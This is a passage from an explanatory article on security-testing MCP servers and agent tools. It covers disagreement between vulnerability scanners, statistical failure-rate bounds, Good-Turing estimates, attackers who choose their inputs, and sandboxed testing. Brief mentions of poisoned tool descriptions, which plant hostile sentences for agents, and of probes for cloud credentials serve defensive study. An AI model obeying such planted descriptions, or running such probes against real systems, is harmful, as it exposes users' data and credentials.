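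The evidence behind the advisories also varies. In one case, database code placed in a search field made the reply much larger, which is good evidence that the server ran the code, and the maintainer released a fix. In another, Padilla asked a tool to fetch an internal address that cloud providers use to hand out credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for his baseline request, and he concluded that the credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but a failed connection can also take several seconds to time out.

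Padilla worked alone with a tool he wrote himself, and he says he has not yet measured the accuracy of its modules against a labelled set of servers. The study would also be hard to repeat, because 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one run (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

### When scanners disagree

Estimates of how many MCP servers are vulnerable vary widely between scanners. Ananto and colleagues cite this finding from MCPZoo, a study by Chen and colleagues that measured servers while they ran.

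Studies of agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) show how large such disagreements can be. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. It also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value for any pair of scanners was 0.082.

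Scanners often disagree because some examine a tool's description while others examine its code. A description scanner cannot detect a missing path check in the code, and a code scanner may miss a hostile sentence in the description. Sun, Kang and colleagues found similar causes of false alarms when they evaluated VIPER-MCP. One rival scanner often treated ordinary file access by a tool as evidence of an attack, and another flagged powerful tools as unsafe based on their descriptions alone.

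A scan that reports no problems can be equally misleading. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner mcp-scan on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner detected only four of the servers, all with poisoned descriptions.

Checking a sample by hand shows which of a scanner's results are reliable. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked 42 findings from each of seven classes, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The scanner was accurate for faults with a narrow textual pattern but poor for those that depend on how a program uses a value. The researchers therefore corrected their estimates separately for each class. One person labelled the sample, so the corrections depend on that person's judgement.

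### What 10,000 clean calls show

Suppose the payment server handles 10,000 random calls without a failure. This result limits how high its failure rate is likely to be, but the rate may still be above zero because any finite test can miss rare failures.

If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that n calls all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

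(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 10,000 clean calls, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean calls | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

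Even a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day on a server that receives a million calls a day of the kind tested. Whole-agent tests usually give much weaker bounds because each run costs more, which limits the number of runs. An agent that handles a timeout correctly in all of 100 independent trials may still mishandle up to 3% of such timeouts.

The bound covers only failures the oracle can recognise. If the tester checks only for crashes, the 0.03% bound does not cover payments booked for minus 40 euros. If the oracle catches a random half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

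The calls must also be independent draws from one distribution, and the bound applies to that distribution. A generator that sends mostly malformed calls provides little evidence about a customer's valid payments. Coverage guidance breaks the independence because the fuzzer chooses later inputs based on earlier ones. The formula also does not apply to the 16 single-fault payment calls, because the tester chose them deliberately. If the server refuses them all, the tester has learned about those 16 calls, but the 17% bound calculated by treating them as a random sample would mean very little.

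### Estimating what is still unseen

A tester may also want to know whether it is worth continuing. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next input will show a behaviour that no earlier input has shown. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like the search for new species, gives the formula:

chance of something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / inputs tried

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 random calls to the payment server and sorts the results:

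| Behaviour | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Payment recorded | 600 |
| Amount refused | 250 |
| Recipient refused | 147 |
| Database timeout | 1 |
| Error while writing the log | 1 |
| Reply cut short | 1 |

Three behaviours appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next call shows a new behaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, the tester can expect to send about 333 more calls before seeing one.

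To see why the formula counts behaviours seen once, we can set aside one of the 1,000 calls and treat it as the next input. Its behaviour would be new only if none of the other 999 calls had shown it, which is true of three calls.

*STADS* applies the same idea to program paths, the different routes that inputs take through the code. In its example, the estimate after 12 hours of fuzzing is 7 in a million. Finding a new path then takes about 1.5 minutes, and the expected time rises to 15 minutes after 24 hours. The tester can use these figures to decide when more fuzzing is no longer worthwhile.

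If no failure has occurred so far, the first one will be a new behaviour, so the probability that the next input fails cannot exceed the true probability that it produces new behaviour. This holds only if the tester's categories separate failures from successes. In the table above, a payment of minus 40 euros would count as "payment recorded", a behaviour already seen 600 times.

The result is also only an estimate. If every observed behaviour has appeared at least twice, the formula gives zero, although rare behaviours may remain unseen. Researchers are still examining how far to trust related methods. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimates of the maximum reachable coverage on artificial programs whose true maximum is known.

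### Attackers choose their inputs

Neither number limits the risk from an attacker who can choose what to send. Suppose the payment server crashes only when the amount is exactly 123.45 euros. There are 50,000 valid amounts in whole cents, so a fuzzer that picks among them at random has a 0.002% chance of hitting the fault on each call. The chance that it misses the fault 10,000 times in a row is:

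(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 82%

The tester would then correctly report an upper bound of 0.03%. But an attacker who reads the source code and finds the faulty amount could crash the server with a single call, and do it again as soon as the server restarts. The random failure rate measures how much of the input space causes failures, weighted by how often the generator visits each part, whereas an attacker needs only one failing input.

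*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits the Good-Turing estimate to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The estimate does not cover an attacker who studies the code or already knows about a fault in the SDK. The bounds also exclude valid payments that the customer never wanted, since these failures cannot be detected by checking the message alone.

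### Testing tools that have real effects

Running 10,000 calls against a live payment server could send real money. Even a probe meant only to read data can change it. Database code that makes a search return every row might delete every row if the tool puts it in a delete command. Padilla limited his tests to harmless commands and controlled inputs, and he left out the denial-of-service modules. But an outsider cannot always tell what a tool will do with an argument, so these tests are safest on an isolated copy of the server with invented customers and no connection to a real bank.

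Such a copy can be hard to set up. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that runs MCP tools in isolation. The system successfully scanned only nine of 28 dedicated MCP servers from a GitHub sample. Differences in dependencies, startup and packaging caused many of the problems.

If testers must use a live service, they need permission from everyone whose systems the calls will reach. The payment server's owner cannot give permission for the bank. A useful agreement names the accounts, the hours, the maximum number of calls and a person who can stop the test. Padilla capped simultaneous connections and reported vulnerabilities privately, but opening a server to the public does not mean its owner has agreed to have it attacked.

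Rate limits slow the tests and can also distort the results. At 60 calls a minute, 10,000 calls take two hours and 47 minutes. If the tester sends them faster, the server may refuse the extra calls before checking their arguments. Suppose only 600 of the 10,000 calls get past the limiter and all 600 pass. The upper bound on the payment code's failure rate is then 3/600, or 0.5%. A test script that counts every refusal as a pass would report 10,000 passes, and the tester would wrongly calculate a bound of 0.03%.

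Earlier tests can have a similar effect. If they use up the customer's daily limit of 600 euros, the server refuses every later payment, including those with invalid arguments that it would otherwise accept. The tester should restore the payment records, limits and logins before each independent trial.

To avoid contacting the bank, testers often use a test double, a small program that stands in for the real service. A simple double might accept every account number, respond immediately and store every idempotency key forever. A payment server could pass all its tests against this double and still pay a supplier twice when the real bank takes 40 seconds to respond or discards idempotency keys after a day.

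The double therefore needs tests of its own. The tester can send the same calls to the double and to the bank's test service, if there is one, and investigate any differences. The double should also be able to delay, lose and repeat replies, because the payment server's retry code runs under these conditions. The tester can then make a few small transfers between their own accounts to check the parts that neither the double nor the bank's test service reproduces.
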